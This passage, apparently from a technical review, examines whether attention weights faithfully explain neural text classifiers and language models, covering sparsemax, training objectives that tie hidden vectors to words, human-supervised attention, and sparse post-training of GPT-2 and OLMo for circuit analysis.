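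Sparsemax usually made the attention weights agree much more closely with the influence of the vectors. Part of this is automatic, because a vector with a weight of exactly zero also has a gradient of zero, so the two rankings agree about it. Agreement with the influence of the words fell in four of the six cases and clearly rose only for the BiLSTM on SST, where the softmax figure varied a lot between texts. Meister and colleagues also used a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity on IMDB, and agreement with the influence of the words declined as they made attention sparser.

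Each vector depends on many words, so a weight on a vector cannot be read as a weight on one word. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the influence on a vector is spread over the input, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). For the BiLSTM on IMDB, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a review of 179 words, that is as spread out as an even split among about 40 words. An attention map that highlights three vectors may therefore reflect most of the review. In the transformers, the influence was slightly more concentrated with sparsemax than with softmax, but each vector was still far from depending on a single word.

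Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention may even encourage mixing, because a network that can read only a few vectors may pack more information into each. Their experiments don't test this directly, and they cite a contrary result from Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made explanations more useful by a different measure. The gradient comparison is also limited because, as Neely and colleagues pointed out, a low correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Still, nothing in these experiments supports choosing sparsemax to find the words responsible for a prediction.

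### Keeping each vector close to its word

If mixing is the problem, the training objective can penalise it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that a classifier has no reason to preserve the identity of each word, since only the final label affects its loss. They tried two extra terms on BiLSTMs. The first, called tying, is

(δ/T) Σ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

where T is the number of words, eₜ is the embedding of word t (the vector that represents it before the BiLSTM reads the sentence), hₜ is the hidden vector at the same position, and δ is the penalty strength. The second term hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict each one from the hidden vector at its position.

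To see whether the attention weights mattered more afterwards, they shuffled the weights among the words. The table shows F1 scores with the learned weights and, in brackets, the points lost by shuffling.

| Data set | Ordinary | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (13.4) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
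| Anemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

Tying made the predictions on SST and IMDB more than three times as sensitive to shuffling, but lowered F1 by about one point. Attaching each word's embedding to its hidden vector made little difference on those two data sets, probably because the classifier could still rely on the mixed information in the hidden vector.

Applying the last layer to each word's vector alone shows the mechanism. In the ordinary model, nearly every word in a sentence, including "the", gave almost the same confident prediction as the whole sentence, so shuffling the attention weights changed little. With tying, neutral words gave probabilities close to 0.5, and only a few words strongly supported the prediction. On AG News, the average probability from a single word's vector fell from 0.89 to 0.62.

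A larger drop under shuffling does not by itself show that attention is faithful. On IMDB the tied model's F1 after shuffling was about 44%, lower than random guessing would give on balanced classes, so some of the drop may come from neutral words pushing most reviews into the same class. Tutek and Šnajder also estimated how much information the hidden vectors keep about their own words. The estimate roughly doubled on SST and IMDB, which is better evidence that a highlighted position represents its word. They don't claim that the method is sufficient. In a small follow-up with deeper networks, its effect often shrank as they added layers, though not consistently.

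Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the architecture instead. Their classifier multiplies each hidden vector by its attention weight and also by a learned score that depends only on the word, not on its context:

output = Σ aᵢ · uᵢ · hᵢ

where uᵢ is the score for the word at position i. A word such as "awful" can thus have a large score wherever it appears.

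They tested explanations by deleting words from the input, starting with the most important, until the predicted class changed. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete across five data sets and five kinds of encoder, including BERT. These results use the simplest version of the word score. The two rows for each ranking use different formulas for the attention scores.

| Ranking | Attention formula | Without word scores | With word scores |
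|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Additive | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Attention weight | Dot product | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Weight × gradient | Additive | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient | Dot product | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The F1 scores stayed about the same. For hospital notes of about 2,200 words, the number of deletions needed with the better ranking fell from about 220 to 44.

Plain attention weights improved much less, and deleting only the top word changed the prediction less often than before (with additive attention, 7.3% of the time, down from 8.4%). The formula would lead us to expect this. If one word has an attention weight of 0.5 and a word score of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 2, the products are 0.05 and 0.4, but a map of the attention weights ranks the first word higher. The gradient with respect to a weight includes the word score, so multiplying the weight by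 its gradient corrects the ranking. That product is therefore the better quantity to display for this architecture.

Comparing deletions between two models can also mislead, because the second model may need fewer deletions if its predictions are easier to change, even if its explanations are no better. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that in most cases the word scores also reduced the deletions needed by rankings that don't use attention, such as integrated gradients. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the model relying on fewer words, which can make it easier to explain but doesn't mean the ranking is more accurate. Deleting random words from both models' inputs would help to separate this effect from an improvement in the ranking.

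### Training attention on words that people marked

A more direct way to make attention look sensible is to train it to match human highlights. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for sentences in which one party has an attitude to another. In "I respect my collaborator", the model has to predict that the attitude is positive, and annotators had marked "respect" as the reason. The objective is

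task loss + λ · KL(human weights ‖ attention weights)

where the human weights are equal for all marked words and zero for the rest. If annotators marked one word, the penalty is minus the logarithm of that word's attention weight, so it falls from 2.3 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.2 at a weight of 0.8. For pairs with no attitude between them, the human weights are equal over the whole sentence. Zhong and colleagues set λ to 0.3.

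When the model only had to decide what kind of attitude a pair had, the highlights raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of news sentences, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, a smaller collection about who helps or harms whom. About 100 marked examples brought a gain of about 2.5 points, so the method doesn't require annotating a whole data set.

On MPQA, crowd workers judged the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for ordinary attention. In direct comparisons, they preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and ordinary attention 18.0% of the time, and called the rest a draw.

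To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most, then counted the words ranked above it by attention. On MPQA, the trained attention ranked an average of 17 words above the most influential one. Those words held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% for a random ranking. The attention maps that people found more sensible were thus a poor guide to the word that mattered most to the model.

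The same training worked well on GFBF. For correct predictions, the number of checks fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and the attention above the influential word fell from 78% to 10%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference. The marked passages in GFBF average fewer than two words, such as "hurt", while those in MPQA average more than four and include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". It therefore seems worth asking annotators to mark short passages, but two data sets can't establish that length is the cause.

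The KL term controls where the attention weights fall, but not what the vectors at those positions contain or how the last layer uses them. Measuring its effect on faithfulness therefore requires applying the same masking test to the model before and after training.

### Removing most attention edges from a language model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continue training a finished language model until almost all its attention edges are inactive. Barez and colleagues trace the technique to SPARTAN, an earlier model trained to predict how objects in a scene will move and interact.

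The method first adds a gate to every attention edge. If a position with query q can attend to a position with key k, the gate between them is 1 with probability sigmoid(q · k) and 0 otherwise. The head computes its softmax weights as usual, multiplies each by its gate, and uses the results to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. The gates reuse the model's queries and keys, so they need no new parameters. Like the L0 gates for weights, they use a smooth approximation to pass gradients through the random sampling step.

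Suppose a query in a GPT-2 attention head has 64 coordinates, and its dot products with the keys at three positions are 3, −3 and −6. Dividing by √64 and applying softmax gives weights of 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18. The gates for these positions open with probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. If only the first gate opens, the head outputs 0.56 times the first value vector, without scaling the remaining weight back up to one.

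Training then penalises the expected number of active edges, which is the sum of these probabilities over all position pairs, heads and layers. For the three edges in the example, the sum is 1.00. Adding the same number to all the dot products doesn't affect the softmax, but it opens or closes the gates, so training can switch off a head at a position without changing how it ranks the other positions.

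Draye and colleagues don't choose a penalty strength. They set a target for the language model's loss, slightly above its original loss, and minimise the number of edges subject to that limit. The objective is

expected edges + μ · (loss − target)

Training alternates between changing the network to lower this quantity and changing μ to raise it. While the loss is below the target, μ falls, so the penalty on edges counts for more and the model becomes sparser. When the loss is above the target, μ rises and prediction counts for more again. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 3.50, a loss of 3.45 lowers μ by 0.005, and a loss of 3.80 raises it by 0.03. Because μ multiplies the task loss, the penalty strength in the usual sense is 1/μ.

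Ramirez and colleagues recommend this kind of automatic adjustment for hard requirements, but here the requirement is on performance, and the model becomes as sparse as it can while meeting it. When one model's loss spiked about a quarter of the way through training, the pressure towards sparsity eased until the loss recovered. A looser performance target speeds up training but risks a worse model. An additional term makes training more stable by keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

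| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Active edges | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Text length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The increases of 0.02 and 0.04 mean that the typical probability of the right next token fell by about 2% and 4%. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

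In a text of 64 tokens, each GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible edges, because a position can attend to itself and to earlier ones. If 0.22% are active, each head has about five. Sparsemax cannot be this sparse, because its weights must sum to one, so each of the 64 positions keeps at least one edge. With gates, a head that has nothing to contribute can output zero. This probably explains why the attention sink largely disappeared. In ordinary GPT-2, the first token receives a large share of the attention in most layers, but in the sparse version its share was close to zero from about the middle of the network onwards.

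The main limitation of these results is that they come from short texts. In a preliminary test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of edges stayed active. The sparse model found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

### Smaller circuits in the sparse models

Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name or a year, to look for circuits. They replaced each attention head's activations with those from the other prompt, ranked the heads by the effect on the answer, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They did the same for edges. On tasks such as working out who receives a gift or choosing a later year, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to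 97 times fewer edges. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads needed fell from 61 to 9, and most of the 9 simply attended to a position a fixed distance back.

The circuits have fewer edges partly because only one edge in several hundred is active, which leaves far fewer to choose from. The reduction in heads is more informative, since the penalty counts edges and a model could have kept a few active edges in every head. Keeping 90% of the preference shows only that a circuit is sufficient, so these circuits need the same checks that exposed misleading circuits in weight-sparse models, such as a nonsense task and new kinds of prompt.

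In a second analysis, Draye and colleagues trained transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, then traced which attention edges carry the effect of one feature on another. Accounting for 90% of an average effect took about 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. Inactive edges contribute exactly zero to this calculation, so skipping them cut the time for one text from hours to minutes.

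The sparse circuits describe the new model and may not describe the original. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The overlap between single edges was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues accept this because they aim to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. Someone who has to explain a deployed model's decisions would therefore have to deploy the sparse version, which requires extra training and has a slightly higher loss.

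### Zero and nonzero edges

In an ordinary transformer, every attention weight between available positions is above zero, so an attention map doesn't rule out any position. But a closed gate between two positions shows that nothing from one position's value vector passed directly to the other through that head in that layer for this text.

A token can still affect the prediction indirectly when no edge connects it to the last position. For example, the third token can pass information to the fifth in layer 2, and the fifth can pass it to the last in layer 6. To rule out a token's influence, one has to trace the active edges back from the prediction through every layer and head and find no path to that token. For a text of 64 tokens, GPT-2's 144 heads have about 300,000 possible edges in total, of which around 660 are active in the sparse version, so a computer can list the paths and a person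 can inspect many of them.

Even without a path, a token can have a small effect, because closed gates don't remove its score from the softmax. In the example with three positions, the first would have a weight of 1 if the others were absent, but has 0.56 when they are present with their gates closed. Changing either of their scores would change the first position's weight. Sparsemax avoids this when a position's score is well below the threshold, because that score then doesn't affect the other weights.

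An active edge is much weaker evidence than a closed one, because it shows only that a head can pass something between two positions. The vector it passes may be short, carry information from other words, or have no effect on later layers. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five edges carried 80% of the effect of the features for "large" on the prediction "small", and all five ran from the position of "large" to the last position. The edges alone didn't show why the heads attended there, so Draye and colleagues traced the features behind the keys and queries. They found that the keys depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", which means the position of "large" already held information about "opposite" when the heads read from it.
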